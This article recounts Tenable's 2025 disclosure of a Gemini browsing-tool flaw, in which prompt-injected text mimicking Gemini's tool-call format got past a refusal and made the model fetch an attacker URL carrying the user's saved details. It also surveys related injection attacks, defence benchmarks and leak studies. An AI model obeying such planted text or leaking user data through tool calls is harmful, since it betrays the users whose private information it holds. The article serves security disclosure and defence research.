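# Liv Matan on data theft through Gemini's browsing tool

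## Gemini's browsing tool, prompt injection and Tenable's disclosure

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, a chatbot that runs on a large language model and can read web pages and store facts about its user. In April 2025, Liv Matan and colleagues at the security company Tenable reported to Google that an attacker could steal those facts through Gemini's browsing tool, which fetches live web pages for the model to summarise. Text from the attacker could make Gemini request a page from the attacker's server with the user's private details written into the page's address, where the attacker could read them. Security researchers call this unauthorised transfer of private data exfiltration.

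According to Tenable's technical advisory, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, the company reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, Google announced a fix on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked. Tenable rated the flaw High. On 30 September, it described the flaw at length in *The Trifecta* (2025), along with two other repaired Gemini flaws, and named the three the Gemini Trifecta. Tenable tested the attack on a mock victim's data and described no theft from a real user.

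The Hacker News' *Google Gemini AI Flaws* (2025) attributes the report to Matan, a senior security researcher at Tenable. His background is in web and cloud security. According to BSides Las Vegas' *Liv Matan* (2024), a conference biography, he had already found vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms, including FlowFixation, a flaw in an Amazon service that let an attacker take over another user's session. The same summer, Tenable (2024) announced his talk on CloudImposer, a critical flaw in Google Cloud that let an outsider run code remotely. The Gemini finding resembles this earlier work because much of it depends on how ordinary web requests behave.

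### Why a language model takes data for instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of any web page or document as a single sequence of small units of text called tokens. It predicts each next token from all the tokens before it. Nothing in this process marks one passage as a command and another as information.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness that engineers have largely cured. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this by sending the developer's command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,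 argues that language models allow no such remedy. He writes that developers can train a model to give priority to real instructions, label untrusted passages or try to detect attacks, but that these methods all add a distinction between instructions and other text that the model itself does not make. He therefore expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and advises them to limit the damage a model can do when it follows an attacker's instructions.

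Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a language model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now use it for jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to produce output its maker forbids. The difference matters here because the user, who is usually the one doing the jailbreaking, is the victim in the Gemini case. Willison also points out that models do not behave identically every time. The same injected text may fail once and succeed on the next attempt, so it is hard to be confident in any defence that relies on telling the model to ignore such text.

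In direct prompt injection, the user enters the attacker's text. For example, someone might copy a paragraph from a website and paste it into a chatbot for an explanation, without noticing that the site has added a few lines to the copied text. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, April 2023) describes an attack of this kind that Roman Samoilenko built against ChatGPT.

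An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model reads, such as a web page, a log or a search history. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter typed nothing unusual and may never see the line, and the candidate had no access to the recruiter's system.

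### What the browsing tool did and what Gemini held

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a web page by itself. When a task requires one, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured command for other software to carry out. For Gemini's browsing tool, the command contained the address to fetch and a short instruction for what to do with the page, such as summarise it. Google's software then fetched the page and passed its contents back to the model.

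Some of these requests may not reach the website. Google offers developers a comparable tool, which, according to Google's *URL context*, looks first for a stored copy of the page and goes to the live site only if it finds none. The consumer app's browsing tool may have worked differently. But even a tool that worked this way would probably go to the live site for an address containing one person's private details, because nobody would have had reason to store that page.

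The details came largely from saved information, which is facts about a user that Gemini keeps and can draw on in later conversations. Google introduced the feature for paying subscribers on 19 November 2024, according to Android Central's *Google's 'Saved Info' for Gemini can remember what you want, just ask* (2024). It was five months old when Tenable wrote to Google about the browsing tool. A user can type facts into a settings page or ask Gemini to remember something. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives mild examples, such as that the user wants vegetarian recipes, owns no car or teaches English. People may store more sensitive things, and Tenable's advisory mentions names, job titles and employers.

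Tenable also listed the user's location among the exposed data, and its example shows a city. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025), in force when Tenable made its report, Google collected the general area of the user's device, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and any home or work address in the user's Google account. The notice covers everything Google collected for the service, and the model could not necessarily write all of it into a web address.

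A web address can carry such data in its query string, the part after a question mark, which the receiving server can read and record. For example, a weather site might use an address ending in "?city=Leeds" to determine which forecast to send. The query string arrives with the request, so the server can record it whether it replies with a blank page, an error message or a normal article. Spaces and some punctuation marks appear in coded form (a space becomes "%20"), but anyone can decode them.

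An attacker needs almost no special equipment for this, since web servers routinely log the addresses that visitors request. OWASP's *9.3 Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL*, part of a security checklist for web developers, forbids sending sensitive data in an address even to a site the user trusts, because copies can end up in the browser's history, in the server's logs and with any intermediary.

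### The older leak through images and links

Well before 2025, attackers had used query strings to get data out of chatbots through the answers shown on screen. Chatbots commonly write in Markdown, a simple notation in which a few characters mark a heading, a link or an image. Rendering turns this text into what the user sees, including clickable links and loaded images. An injected instruction could tell the model to write an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and whose query string contained the conversation so far. To display the image, the user's browser had to request it, and the request sent the conversation to the attacker. The image could be a single pixel, too small to notice. A link worked the same way, except that the user had to click it.

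Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported this leak to several companies in 2023. According to his post *Bing Chat*, he reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and it was fixed on 15 June. Anthropic closed the same route in its assistant Claude, as he described in *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, when OpenAI had declined to act despite having known of the problem in ChatGPT since early April. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger recounts a live demonstration, one day before the first countermeasures appeared in December, in which his server still received a consenting victim's conversation.

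Two of Rehberger's reports concerned Google. The first, on 30 August 2023, was about Generative AI Studio, a product for developers. Google accepted the report within 22 minutes and, as far as he could tell, fixed the problem by no longer rendering links or images. In the Embrace The Red post *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, he judged the risk moderate because the product could not yet load outside content and a victim would normally have to paste the attacker's text into it.

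Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, was a more serious case. It had just gained access to users' emails and documents, so an attacker could share a Google document containing an instruction and wait for Bard to read it. As a defence, Google had a rule that allowed the browser to load images only from approved locations, but these included Google's own domains, where Google lets anyone run small scripts. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger describes writing a script there that copied the query string of every request it received into a document of his. He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a month later that it had fixed it. He could not establish exactly how, but images still loaded and the rule had not changed, so he supposed that Google now filtered out addresses with data in them.

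Willison lists 14 products, three of them Google's, in which researchers demonstrated data theft by prompt injection between April 2023 and February 2025. He writes that the companies fixed nearly all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system while leaving the model as easy to mislead as before. By the time Tenable examined Gemini, Google had restricted images and links in its answers, and Matan's team looked for a way to get data out through a tool instead.

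### The other two flaws in the Gemini Trifecta

To use the browsing tool, an attacker first has to get an instruction to the model. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, the known methods usually involve some deception, such as persuading the user to request a summary of a malicious website. The other two flaws Tenable disclosed let an attacker deliver instructions less conspicuously, and the browsing flaw let the attacker extract data.

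One of them concerned Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google Cloud customers interpret their logs. A request to a web service can leave a log entry, and the visitor can put any text in the field meant to identify their browser. Tenable put an instruction in that field and sent the request to a mock victim's service. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the entry, the summary included a phishing link, and the victim could see the injected text only by opening a panel of additional details. The attacker did not have to log in. Matan also described a worse variant, in which Gemini would look up weaknesses in the victim's cloud settings and place them in a link, though he said only that this "should be possible". Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) dates the company's report to 19 December 2024 and Google's notice of a fix to 5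 March 2025. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links.

The second way to inject instructions was through the user's search history, which Gemini's search personalisation feature reads to tailor its answers. Tenable built a web page whose script started a Google search for the attacker's text in the visitor's browser, then stopped it after Google had logged the search but before the results appeared. Gemini did not process very long searches, so the researchers split the instruction across several. When the victim later greeted Gemini, the reply contained a link with saved information in its address. The victim still had to click the link, so this demonstration used the older method of extracting data. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025 and, after Google had twice asked for more time, published *Gemini Search Personalization Model* on 25 July. Google withdrew the vulnerable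 version of the model. Tenable rated both this flaw and the Cloud Assist flaw Medium.

The name Gemini Trifecta is easily confused with Willison's "lethal trifecta", which he described on 16 June 2025, while Google was still working on the browsing flaw. Tenable's name refers to three faults in Google's products, while Willison's term describes a single system that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. In his view, any such system is open to data theft, even if no one has reported a fault in it, and users who connect tools to a model should avoid the combination entirely. The browsing flaw fits his description on its own, because Gemini held saved information, could read text written by strangers, and had a browsing tool that would contact a server chosen by the attacker.

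## How a web request carried private data to an attacker's server

Matan's team first tried a prompt that directly told Gemini to visit an outside website and send it the user's saved information. The attempt failed because, according to Tenable, Gemini identified this behaviour as odd and possibly malicious.

The researchers used Gemini's "Show thinking" panel to get round the refusal. The panel shows users how the model works towards an answer and which actions it takes. When Gemini browsed the web, the panel displayed the tool call, so the researchers could write a prompt in the same form as Gemini's browsing command.

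The researchers' next prompt had three parts. The first drew Gemini's attention to the user's saved information, a step Tenable calls crucial. The second was a browsing call in the copied format, with an ordinary request to summarise the page. The address in the call pointed to the researchers' server and contained a placeholder for the user's details. The third part told Gemini to replace the placeholder with those details. Because Gemini fills in the details, an attacker could write the prompt in advance without knowing them and use the same text against many people.

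Gemini filled in the placeholder and requested the page. Tenable captured the request on its own server and confirmed that it contained the mock victim's data.

Tenable says Gemini cooperated because the second prompt used Gemini's own language. That prompt also asked for a page summary and never openly told Gemini to send anything to anyone, which may also have helped. The researchers changed several things between the two attempts and published no results for prompts with only some of the changes, so their account shows that the refusal depended on wording but not which part of the wording mattered most.

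### The sample address and the server's log

Tenable's advisory on the flaw, numbered TRA-2025-21, includes an invented example of the finished address. It starts with "http://attacker.com", and the domain name determines which server receives the request. The "q=" after the question mark labels the data that follows, and many websites use the same label for search terms.

The rest of the query string holds the user's details as "John%20Doe%2C%20San%20Francisco%2C%20Gmail%20User%2C%20Project%20Confidential", followed by dots to show that it could continue. "%2C" stands for a comma, so the string decodes to "John Doe, San Francisco, Gmail User, Project Confidential".

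A typical server log would record the request as one line, with the time, the IP address of the machine that made it, and the word GET (the standard command for fetching a page) before the query string. The IP address would probably be Google's rather than the victim's, because Google's software fetched the page. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) includes the log from a similar test on OpenAI's ChatGPT, in which the requests came from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

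If the same holds for Gemini, the attacker could identify a victim only from the stolen details. A name and an employer would usually be enough. A note that somebody teaches English and wants vegetarian recipes would be much less useful, unless the attacker had aimed the text at one known person.

### The checks that were missing

Tenable's advisory lists three weaknesses in the system around the model. The browsing tool did not sufficiently check the domain it was contacting or the purpose of the request. Gemini sent the data without user confirmation. Google's protections against leaks through images and links did not apply to browsing.

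The advisory also describes how Gemini followed a browsing command written into ordinary text and automatically put saved information into the address. Gemini's refusal of the first prompt offered some protection, but it depended on the model's own judgement of what it was reading. A differently worded prompt got past that judgement, and none of the other checks stopped the request.

Asking the user for confirmation might not have prevented the theft. A user who saw only that Gemini wanted to open a web page to summarise it might well have agreed. To notice the theft, the user would have had to see the whole address and read the coded text at its end.

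Tenable says part of the harm is that users are unaware of the attack. Its video of the attack has "Show thinking" switched on so viewers can follow the steps, but the company says a real attack would be much stealthier. A victim who opened the "Show thinking" panel might have seen the call to the browsing tool, but Gemini's answer did not need to contain anything suspicious.

### How much of the attack Tenable tested

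To steal data this way, an attacker has to get text to Gemini, and Gemini has to act on it. Tenable's written accounts document the second step. They include the wording of the test prompt but do not describe a web page, email or log entry that delivered it to Gemini.

Tenable planted instructions when it tested the other two Gemini flaws, but those tests ended with a link in Gemini's answer. None of the company's written accounts describes an attack that runs from a planted instruction to a browsing request.

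Tenable writes that the browsing flaw, combined with a successful injection, gave it "a reliable attack path from infiltration to exfiltration". It does not report how many times the researchers tried the prompt or how often it worked. Because a model's responses vary so much, one captured request is enough to prove that the leak was possible but not that the attack was reliable.

The untested step matters because Gemini might have been less likely to follow an instruction in a web page than one in the user's own message. Tenable observed that Gemini sometimes refused to answer when it detected signs of prompt injection. But Tenable also describes Google's fix as preventing leaks through browsing "in indirect prompt injections", which suggests that Google took the possibility seriously.

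Other researchers have run complete attacks on related systems. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Gemini-powered assistants, tests the most similar product. It describes an email with an instruction in its title that caused Gemini to open a web browser at an address carrying data from the user's emails. The study rates the privacy impact as critical if emails leak and severe if only meeting details do. This attack used a different Gemini function, one that opens a browser, so it does not directly fill the gap in Tenable's evidence.

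The test by Yang and colleagues is closer in method, although it targeted ChatGPT. They built a web page with harmless visible content and instructions that a human reader would not notice, then asked the chatbot to summarise it. Their log for 3 February 2026 shows that ChatGPT fetched the page, then fetched a second page with further instructions one second later. Four seconds after that, it requested an address that contained a fictitious user's date of birth. They used the second page because chatbots often reject a direct request to put personal information into an address, much as Gemini rejected Tenable's first prompt.

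Yang and colleagues also measured how often planted text could divert ChatGPT from the user's task, which is only the first stage of the theft. Their technique succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts, about 72%, and an older one in 4 of 136, about 3%. They report no success rate for the complete leak. The gap between the two techniques is another reason not to estimate a rate for Gemini from Tenable's single prompt. The ChatGPT result makes a complete attack through Gemini's browsing tool more plausible, but it concerns another company's model about eight months after Google's fix.

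Tenable's advisory also mentions "potential cross-product lateral movement" where Gemini connects to other Google services. Lateral movement means using access to one system to get into another, which here would presumably mean reaching material in a service such as Gmail through Gemini. The advisory describes no test of this, and the data in its example is limited to saved information and location.

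### The claim about "millions" and the search for real victims

In the headline of its press release, which appears in KBI.Media's *Tenable Exposes AI Flaws in Google Gemini*, Tenable claimed that the flaws "Could Have Let Hackers Steal Data From Millions". The text below the headline gives no estimate of how many people were at risk and no method for making one. "Millions" may refer to the size of Gemini's audience. The number of people an attacker could have reached would have been smaller than that, because each victim needed to have something worth stealing in Gemini and to use it in a way that exposed the model to the attacker's text.

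The release differs from the technical documents in two other ways. It lists "location history" among the data at risk, which suggests a record of movements over time, while the advisory refers only to location and shows a single city. According to the release, attackers also needed no phishing emails, which fits delivering an instruction through logs or search history better than the older delivery methods. Tenable's written accounts do not combine either of those two routes with the browsing tool.

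Press coverage at the time reported no real attack. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) calls the browsing flaw "perhaps most concerning" of the three, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the researchers' experiment, but neither mentions a victim. Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite* (2025) says the immediate risk was low because Google had acted quickly. It also calls all three flaws critical, a higher rating than Tenable gave any of them.

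The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw, because victims would have had little reason to suspect a theft and the clearest trace would have been in the attacker's own log.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a later survey, examined 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with results from two specialised search services, and confirmed about 15,300 instructions planted for language models to read. Many were attempts to disrupt or detect automated visitors, protect a site's content or improve somebody's reputation. The ten most widespread templates include instructions to produce random numbers and to write a story, but none to provide a user's private data. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

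The survey cannot show whether anyone attacked Gemini in the spring of 2025. The crawl took place after Google's fix, and Khodayari and colleagues found their examples by searching for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Tenable's prompt contained no such phrase, so such a search might have missed a page that used it.

### From the report to the fix

Google acknowledged Tenable's report of 16 April 2025 the next day and classified it as an "Abuse Risk". Tenable asked for updates on 6 May and 25 May, and Google replied both times that it had none. On 5 June Google assigned the flaw a severity of S2, and a week later it awarded Tenable a bounty for reporting it. The advisory does not include the amount.

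Google was still working on a fix on 17 June. It released the fix the next day, 63 days after the report, and Tenable confirmed it on 19 June.

The advisory was public by 8 July, before Tenable publicized it on 30 September. On that July date, Tanzania's national computer emergency response team referred readers to it in *TZCERT-SU-25-2096 (Tenable Security Update)* (2025). TZ-CERT's notice groups the Gemini flaw with flaws in Tenable's own products and advises readers to apply the necessary updates, but Google's repair to Gemini required no action from users.

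### What the ratings mean

Google's label "Abuse Risk" describes the kind of problem, not its seriousness, so it isn't a lower rating than Tenable's High. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines the term as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Its example is a social network that lets people import their contacts to find friends. With no limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users.

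Google distinguishes an abuse risk from a security vulnerability, which has a loophole to close. An abuse risk often comes from the feature itself, so Google would normally keep the feature and add protections. The browsing flaw fits this description well, because the tool was meant to fetch addresses and the harm came from what the address contained. Google also treats a possible leak of personal data as a reason to rate an abuse risk higher.

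Google's bounty rules from around that time do not show exactly how it assessed the report. The March 2025 version of the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It also covered injections into tools whose responses were used in decisions directly affecting users. A theft that copies data without changing anything does not clearly fit either description, but the rules could also cover other behaviour that was clearly a security or abuse issue.

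Cash rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on probability and impact. For probability, Google considered what an attacker would need beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. For impact, it considered the possible harm, including privacy violations, and the number of users at risk.

Tenable's advisory does not explain "S2". It is probably a value in Google's system for tracking faults. Google's documentation for that system treats severity and priority as separate measures of an issue's importance. The closest published scale is in the *Severity guidelines* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. On that scale, S0 is critical, S1 high, S2 medium and S3 low, and the medium level includes "exposure of sensitive user information that an attacker can exfiltrate".

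That wording closely matches the Gemini leak, but the guidelines apply to browser faults, and Google may have used a different scale for Gemini. If Google used the same scale, it rated the flaw one level less serious than Tenable did.

The label is unrelated to the "S2" in a reward programme for AI products that Google launched in October 2025, where S1 and S2 are two of eight categories of attack, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new programme addresses data theft more explicitly than the old rules did. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from Google's main AI products, including the Gemini app.

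Tenable's list of advisories shows no CVE number for the browsing flaw. CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, which security teams use to track what to repair. Most of the Google Cloud flaws on the list also lack one, including two that Tenable rated Critical, so a missing number does not mean the flaw was minor.

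## Why limits on links and images did not stop the leak

On 13 June 2025, five days before it fixed the browsing flaw, Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, a post on how it protected Gemini against indirect prompt injection. The post lists five defences around the model, in addition to training that had made the Gemini 2.5 models harder to mislead. It covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, Google's set of office products, but none of its examples involves the browsing tool.

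### What each defence checked, and when

Content classifiers are separate machine-learning models that scan retrieved emails, files and similar items for malicious instructions before Gemini uses the material. Depending on how much they flag, Gemini leaves out the unsafe parts or gives no answer. The classifiers do not examine browsing requests, so they could have prevented the leak only by catching the text that led to such a request. Google was still introducing them in June.

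Google also surrounds the material with reminders for the model to keep to the user's task and ignore any instructions in the material. These reminders can make Gemini less likely to write a harmful browsing call, but they cannot block the call once Gemini has written it.

Image and link sanitising acts on the finished answer. Gemini does not load images from outside addresses, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service identifies as unsafe, leaving the words "suspicious link removed". Google describes checks on web addresses as "a key protection" against data theft, but the addresses in its examples all appear in answers. Google's software sends a browsing request earlier, when it carries out the tool call, and the requested address need not appear in the answer. Even if Google had run the same check on browsing requests, an attacker's newly registered domain might have passed,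 because the check is designed to detect dangerous sites, not private data.

User confirmation could stop a request because it comes between the model's decision and the action. Google requires it only for certain actions, such as deleting calendar events, and Tenable found that browsing was not one of them. The last of the five defences, a notice with a link to a help page, appears only after another defence has stopped an attack, so the user gets no notice if the others detect nothing.

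Tenable observed three more protections during its tests. Links in Gemini's answers led first to a google.com address, which would let Google check the destination after a click. Gemini also cut suspicious answers short. Neither measure affects a browsing request, which involves no click and does not depend on the answer. Gemini sometimes refused to respond, which could have stopped a request, but only when it detected the attack.

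### Google's own tests of leaks through tools

Google's researchers were already studying the leaks through tools that Tenable calls "a blind spot". In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether text planted in an email or calendar event could make Gemini pass on private data through a tool call, also known as a function call. The team, at Google's AI research laboratory Google DeepMind, had run such tests on successive Gemini models since early 2024.

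The researchers generated thousands of artificial conversations containing a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token. In each test the user asked Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation that contained the attacker's text. The email attack succeeded if Gemini sent the private detail to the attacker, and the calendar attack succeeded if Gemini copied it into the description of an event the attacker had shared with the user. Gemini had to make a working function call, not just write one out as text.

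An attack succeeds when the model, given the user's request, a private detail and the attacker's text, outputs the attacker's chosen function call with the private detail filled in. The attacker does not know that detail in advance, so they must find one text that succeeds as often as possible across many requests and private details. Shi and colleagues measured success on 500 conversations that they had not used to develop the text.

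The researchers developed the attack texts with three automated methods. One of them, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses one language model to propose texts and another to discard weak ones and suggest improvements. They tested 12 combinations of private data, tool and text format on a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. The best text for each combination succeeded in at least 72% of conversations, and for eight combinations it succeeded in more than 95%. Developing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

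Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences, one at a time. In the fixed attacks, they reused texts developed against the undefended model. In the adaptive attacks, they developed new texts with the defence switched on, as an attacker who knew about it might do. These are TAP's success rates for stealing a passport number through the calendar:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
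|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes prompt injection to the model and gives examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text and tells the model to distrust it | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing | Uses another model to reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private data | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that is statistically unlike ordinary language | 99.8% | 62.4% |
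| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has taken place | 18.0% | 26.0% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Asks another model whether the response obeys the retrieved text | 37.6% | 10.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Asks another model whether the response fits the user's request, without showing it the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attack raised TAP's success rate against six of the eight defences. Adapting a different attack method raised the rate against spotlighting from 18% to 82%. The rate fell in some cases, perhaps because the defence gave the automated search less useful feedback. A real attacker could go back to the older text, so the higher rate is the better guide to the risk. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, warns that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense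 of security".

The user-instruction classifier is the closest to the check that Gemini's browsing tool lacked, because it examines what the model is about to do without reading the attacker's text. If the user had asked only for a summary of an email, a request to an unknown server would look out of place. But each of these attacks needed only one extra function call, and Shi and colleagues expect that their classifiers and warning may work less well on longer chains of calls. The warning is also a drawback when users want an assistant to share private details, as they sometimes do with a company they trust.

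Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attack texts paired with safe responses. Across the two tools and three attack methods, this cut attack success rates by about 47 percentage points on average. On a separate set of 1,799 prompts, with attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New TAP texts still succeeded in 53.6% of the email tests and 94.6% of the calendar tests. Google had left the calendar tool out of the training to see whether the protection would carry over. Adding the warning reduced the calendar success rate to 6.2%.

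All these figures are for the model alone, without the safeguards in Google's products, and the published results do not cover browsing, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Tenable's attack would have worked. But they show that Google knew about leaks through tools before it fixed the browsing flaw, so the gap was in its controls on one particular tool.

### Tenable's argument, step by step

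Tenable's research began from the idea that "every output mechanism becomes a potential exfiltration vector". Together with its findings about browsing, this amounts to the following argument:

1. Any output mechanism can carry data out of a system.
2. A tool that contacts outside servers is an output mechanism.
3. Therefore, filtering only the displayed answer leaves a route open.

The opening premise is too broad if taken literally, because an output mechanism leaks data only if the model can put private data into it and an outsider can observe the result. An attacker normally cannot see a timer that an assistant sets on the user's phone, for example. But many tools meet both conditions, including some that never contact an attacker's server. In Shi and colleagues' calendar attack, Gemini only had to edit an event that the attacker could already read.

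A browsing tool sends information out as well as bringing it in, which is easy to overlook. Every request sends out an address, and the one Tenable captured contained private data. A tool that opened only a fixed list of addresses, with nothing added to them, would give an attacker far less opportunity to steal data this way.

The conclusion follows from these premises, but it leaves out some of Google's defences. Its classifiers, reminders and model training all acted before the answer was displayed, but they depended on a model recognising or resisting an attack. The checks that could block something regardless of the model's decision applied only to answers and certain sensitive actions, so they did not cover browsing requests.

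According to Shi and colleagues, training a model to resist attacks is necessary but does not replace checks like this one, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance. They recommend safeguards around the model as well.

### Whether "side channel" is the right term

Tenable calls the browsing tool "a dangerous side channel", though computer security specialists usually use the term differently. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *side channel* as a way to infer a secret from incidental effects of a running program, such as its execution time, memory use or power consumption.

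*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack in which an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a chatbot's replies tries to work out the topic of the user's prompt from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. In the Gemini case, the attacker did not need to infer anything because the web address contained the user's details.

A much older classification fits the browsing flaw better. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let somebody else's program process confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. He divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

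- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** have a proper use but can carry extra information. Lampson's example is the bill for running the program, which could contain encoded data.
- **Covert channels** are not meant to carry information at all. A program might signal to an observer by slowing down the computer, for instance.

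In these terms, the web address was a legitimate channel because it was meant for fetching a page. The calendar leak in Google's tests was closer to a storage channel.

"Covert channel" fits the browsing leak no better than "side channel" does. NIST defines a *covert channel* as a route inside a system between two cooperating parties, but Gemini's request went to an outside server.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. He rejected it as impractical, and it would be just as impractical for an assistant that reads the web. For legitimate channels he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program sends through them. For Gemini, the user would determine the address and the model could add nothing to it.

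Tenable's term, "side channel", suggests that the leak is hard to close. The term usually refers to leaks through running time or power use, which are by-products of computing that engineers cannot simply switch off. But Google's software had the complete address before it sent the request and could have refused to send it. Tenable's use is accurate only in the looser sense that the data left by a route other than the visible answer.

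### The same leak in other systems

Lampson also noticed that customers can see when a program gives wrong results but usually can't tell when it has leaked their data. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often such unnoticed leaks happen with a language model that can make web requests. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an assistant around Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and placed a secret in the text it could see. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the page's title, description, body or link text contained an instruction to send the secret to another server.

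The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It sent nothing to the attacker in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed the leak.

In half of the 480 runs, the page contained instructions to split the secret into four parts and send them separately, which makes each request look less suspicious. The assistant contacted the attacker in only 185 of these 240 runs, compared with 238 of the 240 runs where the instructions were to send the secret whole.

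Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Telling the assistant never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the number of runs that leaked data from 30 to 20, and labelling the page as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved domains stopped every leak, but the test was easy because the researchers had chosen an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list. They point out that a real attacker might send the data through a trusted site instead.

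The 88% figure is little evidence about Gemini, because Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by giving the model minimal instructions and an explicit format for tool calls. In their example page, they openly told the assistant to send a secret key to another server, much like the direct request Gemini refused in Tenable's first attempt. Their finding about harmless-looking answers is more likely to apply to Gemini, because any assistant that makes web requests can do so without mentioning them.

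*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 models, including four versions of Gemini. Each model could search a fictional company's internal documents and read web pages. In a blog post, the researchers hid instructions to look up a secret and put it into a web address, using white text on a white background. They tried 89 attack texts in 12 variations each, or 1,068 attempts per model.

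Attack success rates ranged from 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4 to zero for six models, with no clear relation to model size. The Gemini models leaked the secret in 0% to 1.4% of attempts, although the researchers had added no defences around them.

Rall and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 0.2% of attempts, while in Google's own tests Shi and colleagues found texts that worked against a Flash version of Gemini 2.0 in most conversations. The studies differed in their tasks and tools, and also in the effort put into the attacks. Rall and colleagues used general-purpose texts, some of them public since 2023, and tried each variation once. Shi and colleagues refined theirs against Gemini over hundreds or thousands of queries. Tenable's prompt was also tailored to Gemini, since the researchers had copied the format of Gemini's own browsing command. A low success rate with standard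 texts is therefore weak evidence that Gemini would resist an attacker who had studied it.

Laboratory assistants like these lack the safeguards of a finished product, but *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a widely used coding agent, an assistant that writes and runs software. The paper examined eight such agents and left them unnamed while their makers dealt with the reports. Four had a built-in tool for fetching web pages. One of those fetched pages without asking the user, so planted text could make it send out anything it had in view, including the contents of open files.

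Another agent asked for approval before using its own fetch tool but let add-ons decide whether to ask before using theirs, and a popular web search add-on from Microsoft did not. Lee and colleagues also found that one agent could still leak data by loading an image inside a diagram, so limits on displayed content can be incomplete. The researchers looked for weaknesses and did not measure how often attacks succeed. Coding agents can also access a user's files, so an attack could do more damage than in Tenable's demonstration.

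The closest parallel in a consumer assistant is a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which carries out long research tasks on the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email with hidden instructions could make the feature send data from the user's Gmail inbox to an attacker. The requests carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers and network would not have seen them. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*.

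## How Google and other companies restrict the addresses an assistant may fetch

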